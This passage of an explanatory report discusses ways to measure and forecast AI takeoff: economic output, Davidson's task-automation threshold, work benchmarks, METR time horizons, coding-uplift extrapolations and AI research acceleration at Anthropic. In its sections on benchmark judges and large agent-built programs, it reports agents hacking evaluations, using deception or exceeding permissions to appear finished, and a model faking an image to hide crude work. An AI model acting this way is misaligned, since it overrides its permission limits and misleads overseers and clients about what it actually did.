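If output rises only after the point of no return, it is useless as a warning, however accurately statisticians measure it. Historians could still use figures that show a takeoff five years late. Output may also never rise much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff and others, the median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US growth of only 2.5%. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) puts the forecast at 3.5% for a world of extremely rapid AI progress, far below Kokotajlo's 9%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that AI could become a serious military risk, or reshape the physical world, while people's preference for human-made goods held output down.

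Unrecorded growth mainly distorts comparisons over long periods. A good loses its weight in a chained index only after it has become cheap, so output figures should still show the early years of a boom, when a warning would help. The exception is a technology that is almost free from the start. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagines a pill that adds thirty healthy years to everyone's life. Output rises if the pill starts out expensive and slowly gets cheaper, but may fall if it goes on sale for almost nothing, because much of the healthcare industry collapses. The commenter concludes that GDP growth has "slow takeoff built in as an assumption".

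Output can also rise for reasons other than the work AI does, such as migration, recovery from a war, or spending on AI itself. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that this spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP in 2025. An increase that small could cause a false alarm if forecasters set their threshold too low. False alarms are much less likely if the threshold is a four-year doubling of output. At that level, the main problem is that historians may credit AI with growth that had other causes.

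Better price indices could therefore improve the historical record without making output a timely warning. Earlier signs have to come from measures more directly tied to AI. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI projects is a significantly better guide than world output. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses which metric would have shown computers replacing typists. A count of the tasks that machines had taken over would have done so, even while GDP barely moved.

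## The share of human work that AI can do

Davidson's 2023 forecast measures takeoff by the tasks AI could automate rather than by world output. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them.

Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already be transforming the world by the time it reaches 50%. Roughly half of the world's $100 trillion annual output pays for human labour, so AI that could do 20% of the work would add about $10 trillion a year if businesses used it wherever it was profitable.

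### What the 20% means

*Could readily* means that organisations would profit from adapting their software and working practices to the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. If a hospital could hand over its record-keeping on these terms but decides not to, that work still counts towards the figure.

Davidson also distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. AI can perform a task once a system does it well enough, but it can automate the task only if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. In his simulations, a shortage of chips for running AI rarely delays automation.

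*Cognitive* work is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, which includes far more than office work. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a plumber's cognitive tasks include interpreting the sights and sounds of a fault, choosing a repair and deciding what to do from second to second.

The weights come from pay:

weight of a task = pay earned while doing the task ÷ all pay

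If tasks are weighted by pay, two hours of contract work by a lawyer earning $100 an hour count twice as much as five hours of filing by a clerk earning $20 an hour, though the contract work took less than half the time.

Fixing the weights at their 2020 values preserves a task's importance after AI makes it cheap, but leaves out work invented since 2020. An old base year can also make progress towards full automation look greater than it is. Davidson thinks machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, even though the methods those machines use come nowhere near automating everything.

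### The effective-compute gap

Davidson's model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train them, adjusted upward for better algorithms. His best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations, and that training AI able to do 20% of tasks would take 10^32. The effective-compute gap is the ratio between these two numbers, 10,000.

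The evidence for that number is weak, as Davidson says. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about 90,000-fold. Brain sizes suggest a much smaller gap, perhaps 100-fold. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a tenfold larger one might add 120, which seems enough to cross the gap, and a tenfold larger AI model needs perhaps 100 times the training compute. But if the hardest tasks require AI to train on problems that take months rather than seconds, the gap exceeds 100,000-fold. Davidson considers anything from a 10-fold to a 100-million-fold gap plausible.

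Effective compute is spending on the largest training run multiplied by the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms. In the simplest version of the model, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. Computation per dollar initially doubles at the same rate, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. Companies also devote a rising share of the world's chips to their largest training run, up to a limit. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold later, or roughly 3.2-fold on average.

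If the gap is *G* and effective compute grows by a factor of *r* each year, crossing it takes log *G* / log *r* years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap of 100 | Gap of 10,000 | Gap of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 30-fold | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |

If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year instead of tenfold, AI crosses Davidson's best-guess gap only 1.3 years sooner. The size of the gap matters more, and it is the input with the least evidence.

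### Feedback from automated research

The eight-year figure leaves out any help from AI itself. Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so research goes at least twice as fast. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much that helps. With Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. Output is therefore multiplied by 2 to 8 when AI does half the tasks, but only by 1.25 to about 2 when it does a fifth.

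Davidson expects AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already have automated 40% of the tasks in AI research, which would make progress at least two-thirds faster.

A fuller version of the model, with more bottlenecks, gives 12 years without this feedback and about five with it. Davidson ran many simulations with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values, and the median takeoff lasted about three years. His own forecast had the same median, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks, less than a year after AGI, because AGI would raise the effort going into AI software more than tenfold. The progress that effort would produce depends on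 the returns to software research.

### How the 2023 inputs have fared

These forecasts were made in 2023, and at least one input was soon out of date. The model assumes that investment speeds up once AI could do about 6% of tasks, because investors then "wake up" to its potential. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson guessed this would happen around 2034, which already felt far too late a few months after he published it. By 2025, spending on AI was large enough to show up in American GDP.

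Davidson was deliberately cautious about algorithms. He started from a doubling time of 2.5 years for their efficiency in AGI training, although most measurements had found one to two years. But his argument that superintelligence would follow quickly uses a doubling time of about one year. Using that rate throughout shortens the simple model's eight years to about six.

Davidson's estimates of the training requirements are harder to check, but they may have been much too high. The largest training run in early 2023 used about 3 × 10^24 operations. If effective compute has since grown tenfold a year, it has reached about 3 × 10^28, and even thirtyfold growth would put it at only about 2 × 10^30. Both are far below the 10^32 he thought AI would need to do 20% of tasks. If AI can already do 20%, he overestimated the requirement, perhaps by a factor of thousands. That would also suggest a faster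 takeoff if AGI needs less compute too, because the gap can't be larger than the distance from today's systems to AGI.

Davidson left out shortages of training data and delays in deployment, either of which could make takeoff slower than the model predicts.

### Ability, use and replacement

The tasks AI can do in tests, the tasks people use it for, and the jobs it replaces are different. The freelance marketplace Upwork offers evidence on all three.

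*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) tests AI on real projects that Upwork freelancers had already completed for clients. The best system tested completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. A high score on such a test doesn't mean clients have stopped hiring people for similar work.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what they hire freelancers to do. It finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, so people can use AI more while paying for more human work.

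AI seems to have made some skills less valuable without eliminating the jobs that use them. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang on 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became worse predictors of whom clients hired, and their hourly rate became a better one.

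The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That count may include cuts the companies would have made anyway, and it leaves out any jobs they used AI to avoid refilling when people left.

Davidson's measure requires AI to be capable of doing the work profitably in a real workplace, which is a higher bar than doing well on a test. It doesn't require anyone to have adopted the AI.

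### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval covers a broader range of work than the other main tests. According to Epoch AI, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid, mainly digital occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. A score of 50% in wins and ties means that the AI did at least as well as the professional on half the tasks.

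Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects, including product animations, building plans and music. The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and half took less than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The index excludes physical work, projects that need direct contact with a client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge.

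*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares both tests with APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| Test | Average human time | Who judges | Top scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Human experts | 74% (February), 83% (March) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI with a marking scheme | 30% (February) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Human experts | 4% (February), 16% (July), 41% (November) |

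The 83% is the score Argus Report gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for the later GPT-6 Astra, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* covers newer models, but it ranks them against each other rather than against people, so it doesn't measure the share of human work they can do.

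The November score on the Remote Labor Index is for Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

### Why the scores differ so much

In February, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham were not surprised by the gap, because the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take people longer and AI was weaker at images, sound and video than at text. The first reason now looks doubtful, because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that AI did no worse on projects that took people longer. The kind of work probably explains more of the gap than its length. For example, current models can't transcribe some music that a professional can transcribe quickly, but they can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a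 person hours.

The choice of benchmark also affects which model ranks higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranks above Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval but completes only about half as many Remote Labor Index projects.

Scores also depend on the tools and time AI is given. In early runs of the Remote Labor Index, AI had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 41% therefore comes from better testing conditions rather than better models.

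The choice of judge can more than double a score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older AI models, for which its verdicts matched those of human judges overall. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems still do badly.

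All three tests leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The AI gets fixed instructions and never has to ask the client to clarify them. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files that matter, whereas an employee has to find them among many others. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean people spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, not that AI has taken over whole jobs.

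*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives some support to that view. Hong tried six leading models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Whether AI has passed 20%

In 2023, Davidson inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because automating 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year and estimates of the AI market were only $10–100 billion. But sales understate what AI can do if businesses are slow to adopt AI they could use profitably. An Astral Codex Ten review of Davidson's forecast already expressed uncertainty about whether the share was below 20%.

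Scores of 83% and 41% don't show whether AI can do 20% of cognitive work, measured by 2020 pay, because neither test samples tasks in proportion to what people earned from them that year. If AI could readily do 83% of the kind of work in GDPval and nothing else, that work would have to account for at least 24% of pay for cognitive tasks to reach the 20% threshold. At a success rate of 41%, it would have to account for 48%. Nobody has measured these shares, and doing so would require counting the thinking that plumbers, nurses and drivers do.

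The tests could also understate or overstate the share of work AI can do. Davidson's definition allows a year to adapt software and working practices, which might make AI much more useful than it is in a one-off test. But AI that produces acceptable work 41% of the time may not be profitable if someone has to check everything and redo the rest.

AI could plausibly perform 20% of cognitive tasks by late 2026, but nobody can show that it does or say when it reached that level. It is also unclear whether there are enough chips to automate those tasks everywhere. A better test would draw tasks at random in proportion to 2020 pay, include the cognitive parts of manual jobs, and give organisations time to adapt before human judges assessed the results. Davidson's median forecast is that full automation will come three years after AI reaches 20%, but without such a test there is no agreed date to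 count from. The forecast implies full automation in 2029 if AI reached 20% in 2026, and in 2031 if it doesn't reach 20% until 2028.

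## Automating large software projects

Software is easier to judge than most cognitive work because anyone can run a program and check whether it does what it should. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, says software is also worth measuring because AI companies concentrate on it and skill at it bears directly on AI research. He concedes that the companies' focus may make AI look better than it is at other work. Software is also valuable, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

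The weakest threshold for "automating software" is that AI writes most of a company's code, which a company can reach while people still decide what to write and find the mistakes. Completing a large project from a specification is harder, although someone else has already decided what the program should do. Maintaining a system for months is harder still, because users keep changing their minds, each repair can break something else, and the AI has to notice what needs doing.

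The strongest threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of progress towards these thresholds. It is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI completes at a given success rate.

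METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The easiest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes. One of the hardest, repairing a neural network after part of it has been scrambled, takes an engineer about eight hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

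The last step is to fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time *t*. It can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/*b*). With a 50% horizon of eight hours and *b* = 1, for example, the 80% horizon is two hours.

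A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner. Its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Faster growth, and a test that runs out

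*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Growth has been faster since 2024. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 109 days over that period with its original tasks and every 89 days with an expanded set, or roughly tenfold and seventeenfold growth a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would explain some of the gap between the two estimates.

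In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, that guess already felt much too conservative to her, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The news site Tokenfeed reports METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR (2026) gives its estimate for Opus 4.5 in a note on the limits of the measure.

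| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals overlap so much that these figures alone can't establish that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. They are wide because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that, and Tokenfeed counts only five very long ones among the 228. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks, and a sample that leaves out the hard ones produces an enormous horizon. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

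Adding longer tasks is expensive, because timing three people on each of a hundred month-long tasks would take 25 years of paid work. Cotra notes that METR already has to guess the human times for long tasks more often than for short ones.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more dependable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But if those completion times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

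Even a dependable growth rate is hard to interpret, because a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people can mean a small or a large increase in its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

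The time horizons at 50% and 80% success may not be following the same trend. METR describes the two trends as very similar, but in the comments on the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, one reader argues that the 80% horizon grew more slowly after OpenAI's o3 model, and another reports that some METR staff suspect noise in the recent 50% figures. The difference matters for software because a company may not want to delegate a week's work to an AI that has only a 50% chance of completing it.

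In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI is worse at judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Software maintainers have to make similar judgements about what is worth building.

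### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks suit a newcomer who knows nothing about the project, whereas most programmers work on code they have known for months, to requirements nobody has fully written down. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this makes an enormous difference. Naam estimates that the best models of September 2026 would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

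Naam inferred the 26.7-hour figure, rather than measuring it, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The figure also describes the best model available anywhere. When Naam uses the same models for both horizons, the ratios of benchmark to real-world horizon fall to 33 and 41. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But even if the matched comparison overstated the gap tenfold, real-world horizons would still be three or four times shorter than benchmark ones. METR itself found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

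OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's own agents more favourably, announcing an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both accounts could be right, since an agent might complete a clearly specified three-day job and still fail more than a fifth of the 15-minute jobs that depend on knowing what a colleague meant.

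### Trials with experienced developers

In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI makes programmers faster at their own jobs, which benchmarks can't show. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the AI of early 2025. They were also bad at estimating how much AI had helped them, which is a reason to distrust surveys that rely on such estimates.

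The follow-up found a speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues give as 1.04 to 1.2 times the speed without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February concludes that newer models make developers materially faster, and that the true effect was probably larger than the effect in the raw data. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the developer is a third more productive overall. But the measured effect is zero if the tasks that AI speeds up never enter the trial.

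Many developers now also run several agents at once. Someone who works on three three-hour tasks in parallel and finishes them all in six hours has done nine hours' work, but each task took twice as long as usual. For these reasons, METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

Faster coding may not lead to more finished software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, covered by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but no more shipped software, because people still had to review the code. Measuring uplift in lines of code would therefore overstate the gain in finished software.

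### Large programs built by agents

The clearest evidence that agents can complete large projects comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR. The agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents could do this by mid-2026 for programs that would take people weeks to recreate.

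Rebuilding an existing program comes close to completing a large project from a specification, but it is easier in one respect because the original program already shows everything the new one should do. METR found that agents could complete tasks that would take humans days or weeks when progress was easy to check, including rebuilding existing programs, finding security flaws and making code run faster. They were much weaker when success required strategic judgement.

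A finished program may also be less sound than it looks. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated, such as by hacking the evaluation. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely resorted to deception or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. The maintenance threshold depends on how a program fares after six months of new requirements, which MirrorCode can't measure.

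### Why no time horizon equals Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project originally forecast Automated Coder by extending the time-horizon trend. This meant choosing the horizon at which an AI company could do without its engineers, which nobody knows. Engineers maintain some systems for decades, so perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. But a horizon of a few months might be enough if a team of agents could divide a long project into shorter pieces and pass on good notes. The AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one in early 2026 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

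The shape of the trend matters even more. Suppose the 80% horizon is now three hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.4 doublings, or about 38 months at four months each. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, it takes about 25 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. If Automated Coder requires an unlimited horizon, it would therefore never arrive with a constant doubling time, but would arrive in a little over three years with a shrinking one. Past data can't settle which assumption is right, because METR can't measure the horizons that would best distinguish them.

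### Extrapolating coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times more productive AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = *D* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Here *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U*₁ is the uplift at which AI becomes an Automated Coder, and *D* is the doubling time, in months, of the gain (the uplift minus 1). In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for *U*₀, 20 for *U*₁, and five months for *D*. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would become an Automated Coder in May 2028.

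The required uplift is easier to guess than the required horizon, but today's uplift is surprisingly uncertain. METR's trial gave at most 1.2 before any correction for selection. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Taken literally, those figures imply a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. If the threshold stays at 20 and we count from August 2026, these estimates give very different dates for reaching it.

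| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The dates span two years, and the most useful improvement would be a better measurement of uplift inside AI companies. Staff surveys are easy to repeat, but METR's first trial gives good reason to doubt the amount of uplift they report. The trend across surveys may be more reliable, if the bias stays about the same.

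### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method compares the leading AI developer's annual revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and Lifland and colleagues extend that trend to the revenue they expect a company with an Automated Coder to have.

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift but less closely tied to coding. It can rise because a company gives customers more of its computing power or charges them a higher margin, and the forecasters allow for this by assuming that growth will slow. Revenue can also lag if the company keeps its best coding model for its own staff. As with the horizon, the forecasters have to guess what level of revenue corresponds to Automated Coder.

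All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because he chose the inputs to each one. The dates vary more between forecasters than between his methods. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. These dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

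In November, after new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If so, Halstead's and Lifland's August medians for Automated Coder are probably too late.

### When AI writes nearly all the code

A company could have AI write all its code and still be far from having an Automated Coder. Suppose its engineers used to spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% on design, review and debugging. If AI writes all the code almost instantly, the engineers become 2.5 times as productive, and going back to writing code by hand would cut output by 60%. But if AI couldn't do the other 40% adequately, losing the engineers would be worse, because nobody would be left to design or check the programs. The company would therefore rather give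 up the AI than the engineers. By the same arithmetic, for engineers to become 20 times as productive, the time they spend on each project would have to fall to 5% of what it was.

Conversely, AI could meet the threshold while the company still had good reason to keep its engineers. If AI alone produced 1.2 times as much as the engineers alone, but the two together produced 20 times as much, AI would meet the threshold, yet dismissing the engineers would reduce the company's output by 94%. Therefore, neither the share of code that AI writes nor the number of engineers employed can show whether a company has met the threshold.

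The definition also depends on how well the company could manage without AI. After a few years of delegating to AI, its engineers may be out of practice and its code may have grown too large for them to follow. Losing AI would then do more damage than before, so the company might prefer to lose its engineers instead, even though the AI had not improved. A fairer test would have AI alone and engineers who still work well without AI build similar systems and then maintain them for several months.

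## The speed-up of AI research

Coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also choose which ideas to test, wait for experiments to finish and decide what the results mean, so a company can get much faster at coding without its models improving much faster. Forecasters describe the speed-up with three quantities that are easy to confuse. *Labour uplift* is how many times more productive AI makes the people who use it. The *pace-of-progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier baseline period. The *share of research tasks automated* is the fraction of the work that AI does without a person.

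*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Anthropic staff on average thought the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

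### Why progress speeds up less than researchers do

Suppose AI makes every researcher 1.7 times as productive and changes nothing else. The researchers have more ideas ready to test, but no more computing power to test them with. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, better algorithms arrive about 1.3 (√1.7) times as fast.

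Algorithms are also only one source of progress. The other is larger training runs, which keep growing at their old rate however productive the researchers are. If each source supplied half of the earlier progress, AI capabilities would improve just 1.15 times as fast as before. In general, if *L* is the labour uplift and *a* is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, the pace-of-progress multiplier is

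*P* = 1 + *a*(√*L* − 1)

With *a* at one half, progress that is 1.7 times as fast requires researchers who are 5.8 times as productive.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses a different formula, *P* = *L*^0.55, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. This formula also accounts for limits on computing power for experiments, but it gives higher multipliers for the same uplift because it doesn't separate out the growth of training runs.

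| Labour uplift | Pace of progress by Kwa's formula | Pace of progress by Cotra's model, with *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Doubling the pace of progress therefore takes an uplift of about 3.5 by Kwa's formula, and roughly 4 to 9 by Cotra's estimate. Cotra then raises that estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Each further improvement takes more work, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra stresses that the 10 is very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

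An uplift of 10 is also more than it sounds. Ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one person, because they have to coordinate. Cotra compares the uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and Anthropic probably couldn't have matched that speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The share of tasks automated is harder to connect to either of the other quantities, partly because AI changes which tasks people take on. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. If AI does all the coding for an experiment nobody would otherwise have run, the automated share rises even though AI has replaced no human work. The effect on progress depends on how useful the experiment is.

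### Superhuman AI Researcher

A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a higher standard than Automated Coder because the AI has to do all of AI research, including choosing what to investigate, and is compared with the best researchers anywhere rather than the company's own engineers.

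No company is likely to test this directly, since it would have to assemble the best researchers in the world and take away their AI. Nobody can infer the answer from the pace of progress either. People working with very good AI assistants might double the pace even if the assistants could achieve little alone, and a Superhuman AI Researcher might raise the pace only modestly at a company with almost no spare computing power for experiments.

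Anthropic seems to be in the first situation. Brinsa describes METR's findings as mainly about AI that helps people do research. Some staff saw early "signs of life" in more autonomous work and thought significant contributions of that kind might come soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that Anthropic, in its 9 November safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, judged that the model was not close to being able to replace all the company's research staff.

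### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside measurement of the speed-up at any AI company. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

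Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also describes the terms of METR's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

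The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rose almost as much in the year to October 2026 as they would have in two years at the old pace.

METR could place Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the day each became available to most of the company's employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that with public models alone, someone could still believe that progress jumped once at Claude Mythos and then continued at the old rate. An estimate in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, was about 1.7. Adding the newer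 internal models raised it to 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

### How far to trust the 1.9

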